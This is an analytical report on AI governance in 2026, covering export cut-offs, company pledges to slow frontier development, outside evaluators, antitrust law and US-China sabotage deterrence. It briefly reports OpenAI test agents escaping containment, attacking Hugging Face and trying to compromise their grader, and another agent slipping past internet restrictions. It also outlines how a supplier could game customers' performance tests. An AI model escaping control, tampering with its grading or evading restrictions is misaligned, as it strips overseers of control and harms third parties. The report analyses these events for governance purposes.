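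Anthropic also expected many other developers to have similarly capable models within six to 12 months. If that was right, losing access to Anthropic's models should do less damage over time, because customers could get comparable models elsewhere.

A future order to shut out foreign users could be easier for Washington to sustain. In June, Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. It has since updated its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq. If it can now identify foreign users, the government could shut them out without American customers losing access or complaining.

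Anthropic's firmest published commitment is its ban on companies "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions", such as China, announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The ban applies wherever these companies operate, so a Chinese group cannot avoid it by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. It took effect immediately and also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

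Anthropic enforces the ban itself by closing accounts, and it listed no exceptions. The US government is unlikely to override the ban, because it also wants to keep frontier AI from Chinese companies. Anthropic explained that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, regardless of what their staff want. European governments similarly worry that US law could force American suppliers to break promises, even if their managers made them sincerely.

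This exclusion gives its targets no reason for restraint. A Chinese-owned company can regain access only by changing owners, not by behaving well, so its obvious choices are to use Chinese models, build its own or get around the ban. Schelling's point about assurances applies only when the aim is to change someone's conduct, and Anthropic was trying to deny these companies a capability.

### Ways to make a promise firmer

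An export order can block a company's future actions, but it can't easily undo past ones. The safeguards below are ordered from weakest to strongest by how well they would withstand such an order.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs the company | Whether an export order defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Sudden changes the company makes for its own reasons | Slower changes, and continued service to customers it has come to distrust | Yes, because the government sets the deadline |
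| Contract with damages | A cut-off for commercial convenience | Possibly enormous liability | Service stops, but the customer may get money |
| Duty to litigate | Quiet obedience to a legally doubtful order | Legal fees and a fight with its own regulator | Usually, unless a court acts quickly |
| Hosting on the customer's soil | Loss of service when links abroad fail | More sites to build and guard | Partly, because updates and support stop |
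| Customer-held weights | Remote switch-off | Risk of theft, and little view of how customers use the model | Only for later versions and support |
| Open release | Any later refusal of that model | All control over its use, and many sales | Only for models not yet released |

Notice periods are useful mainly when the supplier itself decides to change something, and even then AI companies want them short. Microsoft used to give customers at least six months' notice before letting a new subcontractor handle their data. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reports that in May 2026 it cut this to 30 days for subcontractors that support AI functions. Customers can block the new subcontractor for six months from the notice. After that, a customer that still objects may have to cancel a whole suite of products, including its email, so the notice helps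 little if it has no alternative supplier.

Damages would help more if the contract made the company pay even when a government caused the cut-off. A large AI company would then have a strong reason to lobby against an order to cut off foreign customers. But commercial contracts often excuse the supplier in that situation, and a small company could go bankrupt if it had to compensate every foreign customer at once.

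A duty to litigate requires a company to challenge a cut-off order in court, which can restore the service itself. The duty would have had some force in June because the order's legal basis was weak. Microsoft points out that it sued the Obama administration four times. But Commerce lifted the June order after 18 days, and most lawsuits take far longer. The duty matters in a short cut-off only if a judge suspends the order while the case continues.

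Microsoft runs most of its European data centres itself, so an American order could still reach the people operating them. Bleu in France and Delos in Germany run separate versions of its cloud with local staff, which gives them a better chance of staying in service, but they would still depend on Microsoft for updates and security fixes. Forrester's *Microsoft Races To Reassure Anxious Tech Execs In Europe* similarly argues that putting Microsoft's applications on European companies' clouds helps competition but leaves Europe dependent on Microsoft. Local buildings do give the host country some influence. Microsoft wrote that its investments "aren't on wheels", and a European government could put pressure on a company that obeyed Washington too readily.

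A customer that holds a model's weights can keep using the model after the supplier stops providing it. *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026) describes AI models running on customers' own equipment, some of it with no outside connection, but doesn't name the best closed models among them. Developers have good reasons to hold those models back, since every copy is another target for thieves and a disconnected customer could remove the safeguards without the developer noticing. A developer could encrypt the weights and make the customer renew the key every month, but then the developer could be ordered to stop the renewals.

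The copy also has to be abroad before the order arrives, because sending it afterwards would be an export. Microsoft's Swiss backup works this way, and a neutral party could similarly hold model weights. The customer would also need the right to use them in advance. Washington could still punish a customer that used its copy, for instance by refusing it new chips. The customer may also lose some contractual protection by running the model itself. An older version of Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* excluded AI services on a customer's own hardware from the Data Protection Addendum.

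Damages and weights have different effects in the earlier example of an ally choosing whether to rely, hedge or build. In that example, access was worth 10, an unprepared cut-off left the ally with 1, and the ally hedged when it put the probability of continued supply, q, below two-thirds. Suppose damages add 2 after a cut-off. The ally collects them whether it relied or hedged, so it still hedges when q is below two-thirds. But it no longer builds its own programme, however low q is, because hedging is now worth at least 5 and building only 4.

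Suppose instead that the ally gets no damages but holds a copy of the weights that is worth 6 after a cut-off. It relies on the supplier at any q, because it would be better off than if it built, even if a cut-off were certain. The supplier loses influence, because a misstep by the ally that lowers q by 0.1 now reduces the ally's expected payoff by 0.4, compared with 0.9 without the copy. The supplier regains that influence as the copy goes out of date, and a government can block each replacement.

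Open release is an even firmer commitment, because a customer doesn't need the developer's permission or a friendly government to get a copy. But everyone else can get one too, including the Chinese-owned companies that Anthropic excludes, so no developer can use open release to reward particular allies. If a model is dangerous, the strongest promise its developer could responsibly make is probably to let customers hold the weights at a few well-guarded sites.

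### When access gets worse without ending

A customer notices at once when a supplier refuses access, but may not notice a weaker model, less computing power for each answer, or a filter that blocks more requests. Leicht warns that suppliers can always invent a shortage that no contract covers. A government could also privately ask a supplier to reduce service, avoiding protests like those that followed the June order.

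Suppliers already give customers different levels of access to their models. Under OpenAI's Daybreak programme, a version called Blue has looser cybersecurity safeguards than ordinary commercial models, and Red offers a different model for more advanced simulated attacks, according to CyberScoop. Approved partners get one or the other depending on their needs, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. OpenAI does this openly and for sensible reasons, but if it quietly tightened the safeguards for one country, users there would see only a model that refused more often and found fewer flaws.

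Most of the safeguards in the table do little about this. Microsoft's duty to litigate applies to orders that suspend or end a service, so it might not cover an order to slow one down. A customer claiming damages has to prove what it lost. Customer-held and openly released weights solve the problem, because the supplier can't change a file on someone else's machine.

A hosted customer can at least test for a decline in the model's performance by giving it the same kind of tasks every month. Suppose the model normally solves 80 per cent of them and the supplier secretly weakens it to 75 per cent. With 100 tasks a month, the scores for two months would typically differ by about six points through chance alone, enough to hide the five-point drop. With about 1,100 tasks a month, the customer would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. At 10,000 tokens a task, that would take 11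 million tokens a month, a tiny amount compared with NATO's 300 billion.

The supplier could still cheat by recognising the test questions and answering only those at full strength. To prevent this, the customer would have to write new tasks regularly and mix them with ordinary work, or get technical proof of which model is running on the supplier's chips.

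## Company pledges to slow down together

AI companies also make promises about how fast they will develop frontier models. A company that slows down alone can lose customers, staff and its place at the frontier, so many of these promises depend on what competitors do. In September 2026 the leaders of four of the largest AI companies publicly agreed that development should slow. Two of the companies later described interruptions to their own training, but competitors have mostly been unable to verify them.

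### Promises before 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. But OpenAI itself would estimate that chance and judge whether the rival cared enough about safety, so it could keep competing for years without clearly breaking its promise.

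Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reports that in May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested either a government-led project or a collective agreement to limit the growth of AI capability. They thought stopping development altogether would require something like a global surveillance regime.

Anthropic instead tied its promises to its own models. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set safety levels with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, and other leading companies then wrote similar policies. Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections without the full definition, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had revised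 the policy in October 2024 and that the current version contained capability thresholds for level 4. The detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had originally promised were still missing.

Anthropic disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy. But a company that can rewrite its policy can drop a promise from the next version without ever violating the version in force. A competitor that had slowed down in reliance on the original promise would have had no say in the change.

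A company can also make its pledge depend on what its competitors do. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (June 2026) describes and criticises a pledge by Anthropic to slow down only if every rival did the same. The condition protects Anthropic from falling behind, but it also makes the pledge unlikely to take effect, because a single company that always refused would release all the others. If each of four rivals had an independent 80 per cent chance of slowing down, the chance that all four did so would be only 41 per cent.

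### From the July statement to the November delay

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. The statement does not commit either company to slowing down.

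That month OpenAI also lost control of about 1,200 AI agents during a test. The agents escaped their closed environment, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Holland & Knight report that the agents also tried to compromise the software that was grading them. Siddiqui reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that by 11 September Altman was discussing, at a staff meeting, a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

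Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) the next day. He wanted to slow down for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and he feared that within six to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei said explicitly that "pacing" did not mean halting training.

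*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three competitors responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but thought the details needed work. Altman also promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes, while Musk named no policy. Anthropic's main rival therefore matched the essay's one specific promise on the same day, but the responses to the general call to slow down included no dates or limits.

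Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. But KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns.

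None of these releases was defection, because no company had agreed to wait. Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators, and it had probably trained Opus 5.5 well before the essay. Still, competitors would have learned little from the essay that autumn about whether Anthropic meant to slow down.

On 29 September President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of these measures. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing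 method. The accord also has no provisions on the speed of AI development, and Trump had already rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Anthropic made the first dated promise about speed on 30 November, eleven days after its stock market debut. It would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* gives the main reasons as protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. Amodei promised to extend the delay if the company was not satisfied by January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens already moved.

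Six weeks is a substantial delay if Amodei is right that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, because it would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. He puts Chinese companies six to 12 months behind, and the same delay would use up 12 to 23 per cent of that lead.

The delay is less impressive given how quickly Anthropic's models have been improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, which it does not, Anthropic would make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as in 92 weeks at the old speed, provided it kept up the faster pace.

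In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also asked for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier in general. One proposed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

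Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold. The company also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", but did not say how long the pause lasted. It announced no new delay to match Anthropic's.

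The September pause followed a series of safety incidents, according to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In one, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached public chatbot services, and users' images leaked. A company in that position has its own reasons to stop and repair its systems, so the pause is weaker evidence than Anthropic's delay that a company will slow down for the sake of a common standard.

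### What would count as a breach

| Promise | Type | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will assist a safety-conscious rival close to AGI | Conditional on others | OpenAI keeps competing after a rival clearly meets the test |
| Anthropic will slow down if every rival does | Conditional on others | All rivals slow down and Anthropic doesn't |
| Anthropic and OpenAI will admit outside evaluators | Unilateral | Evaluators report that they cannot see or publish what they need |
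| Six companies will set up the accord's controls | Unilateral, though signed together | A company has no outside auditor or board committee |
| Anthropic will not begin pretraining its next model before January | Unilateral | Internal records show an earlier start |
| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research | Unilateral | Internal records show such use within 14 days |
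| AI companies will keep below shared capability limits | Conditional on others | Nothing yet, because no limit exists |
| AI companies will wait 60 to 90 days between model generations | Request for law | Nothing until Congress passes it |

An outsider could detect a missing board committee fairly easily, but if Anthropic broke either of the two promises that restrict its speed, the evidence would be only in its own records. Amodei also makes a broader promise, that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. To prove that Anthropic had broken this promise, someone would have to show what the company's leaders believed.

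Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI did not specify where the first capability limit should lie, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI also wants to measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and the figures it has published come from its internal code.

### The sceptics' case

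Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and the company decides which research counts as safety and which as capabilities. Meanwhile, the products that bring in money this quarter came out on schedule.

The same article reports that Anthropic's October share prospectus had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. This makes the November announcement less new but easier to believe, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties. Because those penalties are for describing the delay falsely, they would not stop Anthropic from ending it.

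Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Some of that rise came from index funds, which had to buy the shares because a major index was adding the company that day. But if investors also welcomed the news, the company gave up less by delaying than it seems, and the delay is weak evidence of its resolve. OpenAI's case is also ambiguous. When Altman raised a joint pause in September, the company was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the proposal reflected restraint or a shortage.

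David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls for pacing were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies that helped write them. Anthropic's delay partly meets this challenge, but it doesn't answer thezvi's objection, from the other side of the debate, that Anthropic races to the frontier to set an example there, and so encourages others both to be careful and to race.

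### Evaluators with an employee's access

Only one of these promises, to let outsiders work inside the company almost as employees do, directly concerns access. It matters to competitors because each wants to know whether the others are keeping their word, but none would let a rival's staff in to check. OpenAI complains of having to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies, restraint is also harder to sustain when a company can hide its progress until release.

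Anthropic announced its terms with METR in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

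Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has set up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which gives evaluators who want to keep their role some reason to be lenient. According to thezvi, the arrangements fall short of the full access the companies promised because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

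The conflict between secrecy and verification is greatest over speed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, but a rival would want some of those details to check that Anthropic had slowed down. An evaluator could partly solve this by confirming a single fact. For example, METR might certify in January that pretraining had not begun early, without describing the model. Anthropic's redaction rules would have to allow this, and OpenAI would have to trust METR.

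Anthropic withholds its architecture from evaluators partly because they may also work for other companies. METR's team at Anthropic is kept separate even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects secrets, but it would also make it harder for METR to compare two companies using inside information, so each competitor would depend mainly on what METR published about the other.

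METR's estimate that Anthropic's speed had doubled is an encouraging example, since it was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown. But it might also alarm competitors. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that discover they are close in capability cut safety to get ahead, and a company that discovers its rival is speeding up could react the same way. Evidence that a rival is keeping a promise should reassure competitors, but evaluators given honest access will sometimes find that it is breaking one.

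Anthropic could withdraw this access from METR's staff at any time, but doing so would also be embarrassing, because employees, customers and competitors would hear about it. In Fearon's terms, the evaluators' access ties the company's hands somewhat, whereas the training delay is a sunk cost.

### Promises with a penalty

None of the 2026 pledges has a stated penalty for breach. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models the effect a penalty could have. In the model, two companies race to dominate a market with AI, and each works either safely or unsafely throughout. Working safely costs 1 per round. Working unsafely avoids that cost and is 1.5 times as fast, but it may lead to a disaster that wipes out all the company's gains.

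Each round produces a benefit of 4, which the companies share in proportion to their speed. The winner also gets a prize of 10,000, and if the companies tie, each gets half. At the safe speed, the race takes 100 rounds on average. The table below applies the model's payoff formula to three levels of risk chosen for illustration. Payoffs are averages per round, so the prize adds more to the payoff when the race ends sooner.

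| Chance of disaster if unsafe | Both safe | One unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 each | 121.9 for it, 0.6 for the other | 61.6 each |
| 50% | 51 each | 76.2 for it, 0.6 for the other | 38.5 each |
| 90% | 51 each | 15.2 for it, 0.6 for the other | 7.7 each |

At 90 per cent risk, a company has no reason to cut corners if its rival works safely. At 20 per cent, both companies do better by taking the risk. The middle row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies cut corners and get 38.5 each instead of the 51 they would get by working safely. With these figures, the dilemma arises at risks between about 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues argue that below that range, a rule that punishes all risky work does harm because it prevents innovation that would have benefited both companies. A regulator seldom knows in advance which range the risk falls in.

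In the model, two companies can agree before the race to work safely, at a small cost. The agreement holds only if both accept, and a company that refuses may take risks without punishment. A company that promises and then cheats is slowed down, either by the other company, which also slows itself by punishing, or by an outside institution. Some companies promise falsely, and some promise sincerely but leave the punishing to others. Over time, companies copy whichever strategies earn the most.

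Punishing a cheat also slows the company that does the punishing, and how much it slows matters a good deal. In one of the paper's cases, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the honest company's from 1 to 0.7, so the honest company is now faster. In another case, the honest company also loses 1, so it stops while the cheat continues at 0.5. An outside institution avoids this problem because it isn't in the race.

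Han and colleagues find that voluntary commitments with sanctions lead to good outcomes for society in all the short races they consider. In the dilemma range, these commitments produce more safety than punishment alone, and where the risk is low, they leave companies free to innovate. Companies have a reason to promise because those that want to work safely do so only with a partner that has promised. Anthropic's June pledge was conditional in the same way, but it had no penalty for a company that agreed and then cheated.

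The model makes the problem easier than it is for frontier AI in two ways. In the model, a disaster destroys only the gains of the company that took the risk, whereas an AI that attacked the wider internet would also harm competitors and the public. If the model included that harm, taking risks would benefit everyone in fewer cases, and letting companies refuse the promise would look less attractive. Companies in the model also find out whether their partner cheated, which in practice would require something like METR's access.

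### Antitrust law

Companies could have trouble making such an agreement lawfully in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts could treat a promise among competitors to develop AI more slowly as an agreement to restrict output. Holland & Knight explain that the result would probably depend on how a court classified the agreement. A court would condemn a "naked" restriction, one whose only purpose is to limit production, without weighing any benefits, and a safety argument would be unlikely to save it. If the restriction was part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

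In the antitrust case *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they needed a ban on competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. AI companies could argue that the danger from AI is far greater and better documented, but a court would judge that argument after they had already slowed down together.

Companies can reduce the legal risk through an agreement's wording and structure. A court would look much more favorably on an agreement to fund safety research jointly, with each company setting its own development schedule, than on an agreement to slow down, but the research agreement would not address racing. Existing law on joint research ventures gives only partial protection. Unilateral steps are safer because a company can delay its own model or admit evaluators without making an agreement with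 a rival. This may be one reason the firmest promises of 2026 were unilateral.

Antitrust law also makes it difficult to penalize a company that breaks a slowdown agreement. A court would be unlikely to enforce an agreement it considered illegal, and companies that jointly punished a violator, for instance by refusing to deal with it, could face antitrust claims themselves. Amodei acknowledged that the second step of his plan might need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. The White House Accord commits the companies to meet regularly on safety standards, but a voluntary agreement cannot exempt them from an act of Congress. Even if the current administration chose not to sue, private plaintiffs still could.

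## Threats of sabotage and promises of restraint between the United States and China

Companies that want to slow down together can ask their government for a law, but the United States and China have no common government. Each may fear that the other will use AI to win lasting military dominance. Patell and Guest call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that a country can get its way indefinitely by every kind of power. A country that fears falling behind can threaten to sabotage the leader's AI projects. The leader can try to calm that fear by promising restraint in how it would use its advantage.

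### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict that any great power would disable a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded, and that expecting this would discourage rivals from trying. They call the standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think it is already the default because AI projects are so hard to protect. Missiles can hit any data centre above ground. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, and hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it.

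A state would start by spying on a project's staff and their messages. It could then steal the weights or quietly corrupt a training run, which the victim might mistake for an ordinary bug because training often goes wrong. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Despite its name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on striking first, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AI race in which the winner dominates the loser completely. The victim of a nuclear attack may still have missiles to fire, but the loser in this model cannot retaliate, so a threatened state has to act before its rival finishes the project.

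Hendrycks and his co-authors want the two sides to keep their projects vulnerable on purpose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences in 1972. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that once projects could resist hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. MAIM therefore conflicts with ordinary security measures. Anthropic gave better protection against theft as a main reason for delaying its next model, and the same protection would block some milder forms of sabotage.

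### What each side would have to see

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a decade of development would take a year.

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is being used to run a chatbot or to design the next generation of AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a government could either raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, or it might miss a better algorithm that needs few chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model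 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the United States had followed Chinese AI for years.

False alarms would be common even with good intelligence, because most large AI projects are harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that one project in 100 is a real attempt at dominance, and that spies flag 90 per cent of real attempts and 5 per cent of harmless projects. Out of 100 projects, they would flag about five harmless ones and usually the real one, so more than 80 per cent of alarms would be false. A government might still act on them if it thought missing a real attempt would be fatal, and its rival, knowing this, would have a reason to attack first.

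A government also needs time to respond. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) points out that deterrence assumes a stage of progress that outsiders can both detect and interrupt before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI. Abecassis thinks recursive self-improvement might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that most projections have it taking months or years. If it proved too fast, they would set the red line earlier and enforce it with inspections.

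### Whether a vague red line is enough

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME opinion article by the proponents of MAIM, called for the United States to make clear that a destabilising project would provoke retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja later defended some vagueness. They point out that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and that no rival has taken down the power grid. They accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague to influence anyone. They expect governments to clarify a vague threshold through regular talks or, failing that, through small acts of sabotage that show where it lies.

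A red line against recursion is harder to stay clear of than one against attacking a power grid. A foreign government can easily avoid attacking a grid, and it loses little by staying well clear of the line. AI companies, however, train new models all the time to earn money, and they already use AI in their research. To stay well clear of recursion, a company would have to give up useful automation without knowing how much was safe. The threat would then lack the assurance that Schelling thought essential.

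Gradual change is also hard to punish. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, warns that the United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time, so that China never saw an obvious moment to act. Schelling expected vague limits to attract small tests like these. Delaney also gives the best argument that vague limits can still deter: NATO has never specified exactly what would make it fire, but Russia would probably send more drones and jets into NATO airspace if it knew that nobody would shoot them down.

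### Delaney's odds and the reply

Delaney and Peter Wildeford had criticised MAIM earlier. They doubted that either country could get far enough ahead, since the two were probably only months apart, and they doubted that governments would see the danger in time. They also argued that sabotage lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution that support nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that spies and military hackers prepare sabotage even when the stakes are low. They add that sabotage works even if nobody knows who did it, because the project still fails.

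Anonymous sabotage can stop a project, but it is a poor warning. If engineers blame a failed training run on faulty software, their government won't learn that a rival found the project unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore can't easily rely on the same attack to be both secret and a signal.

In a later article, Delaney took account of their reply and divided the prediction into three claims. The estimate for each claim assumes that the claims before it are true.

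| Claim | Delaney's estimate | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
| China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | 60% | China may fear escalation or expect to catch up |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | Hawks may prevail, or Washington may think China is bluffing |

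Multiplying these together gives about 25 per cent. They are one analyst's judgements, and raising each by ten points would give 39 per cent. Delaney also defines the second claim in terms of actual attacks, so the estimate gives little idea of how often the threat alone would be enough.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a country that gives in to a threat of sabotage loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack. Suppose that a successful dash for frontier AI is worth 100 and a lost programme is worth 0. Even a 5 per cent chance of escaping sabotage then makes the dash worth trying. If stopping instead brings something worth 20, such as a matching halt by the rival and a share of its technology, the dash is worth trying only when the chance of escape is above 20 per cent.

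Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a country determined to race. Such a country has to spend money on fortifications, may choose less dangerous research methods, and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They also doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences when facing such resistance. The three effects they describe could provide more time, but a country is more likely to stop if it gets something in return. Delaney thinks China might offer to limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown, which would make the slowdown easier for Washington to accept.

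### How a leader could promise restraint

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that reassurance would work, since Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Patell and Guest think such a promise deserves closer study. They define restraint as the United States not threatening the survival of other countries, even if it could easily do so. They argue that this would serve American interests, because a war to stop American AI would be very damaging to the United States even if it won.

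In the model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and China can't tell which. The United States sends a signal of restraint, and China then either attacks or waits. If China attacks, each side loses *c* in the war that follows. If it waits, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive United States gains *V*<sub>D</sub> by dominating China, and China loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, more than it would lose in a war. A restrained United States gains nothing from domination.

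The table applies the model to invented numbers. War lowers each side's payoff by 20, while domination adds 100 to an aggressive United States' payoff and subtracts 100 from China's.

| Type of signal | When the United States pays | Example | What an aggressive United States does later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | Keeps the promise if the penalty is at least 100 |
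| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens | Money spent on making AI follow rules against domination | Breaks the promise |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever happens | Continued funding of that research | Breaks the promise |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds | Keeps the promise if the deposit is at least 100 |

Sunk costs never affect the later choice, and here they also can't reveal whether the United States is restrained or aggressive. A restrained United States would pay up to 20 to avoid a war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 120, because peace also gives it the chance to gain 100 by domination. Any payment high enough to deter the aggressive type would therefore deter the restrained type too. The aggressive type has more reason to pay for a signal here, whereas in Fearon's original setting the state with the stronger resolve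 did.

Tying hands and reducible costs both face what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. The penalty for breaking a commitment has to outweigh the gain from domination, which might be enormous. A sum that looks huge today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. Other governments would also have less power to punish that country. Concern for its reputation might still restrain it, since without a good reputation it would have to rule by force instead of leading by example, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough on its own.

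The type shift problem is that a government's intentions may change after it makes a promise. A new president may want different things, and great power may change the same president's aims. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained United States turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. China waits only if *p* is no higher than *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>, which is 20 per cent in the example. If China's loss from domination, *V*<sub>B</sub>, were 1,000 instead of 100, the limit would fall to 2 per cent. This limit applies when China is relying on America's present aims. A penalty big enough to deter even an aggressive government would still work after a change of president, unless the new president valued domination even more than that government did.

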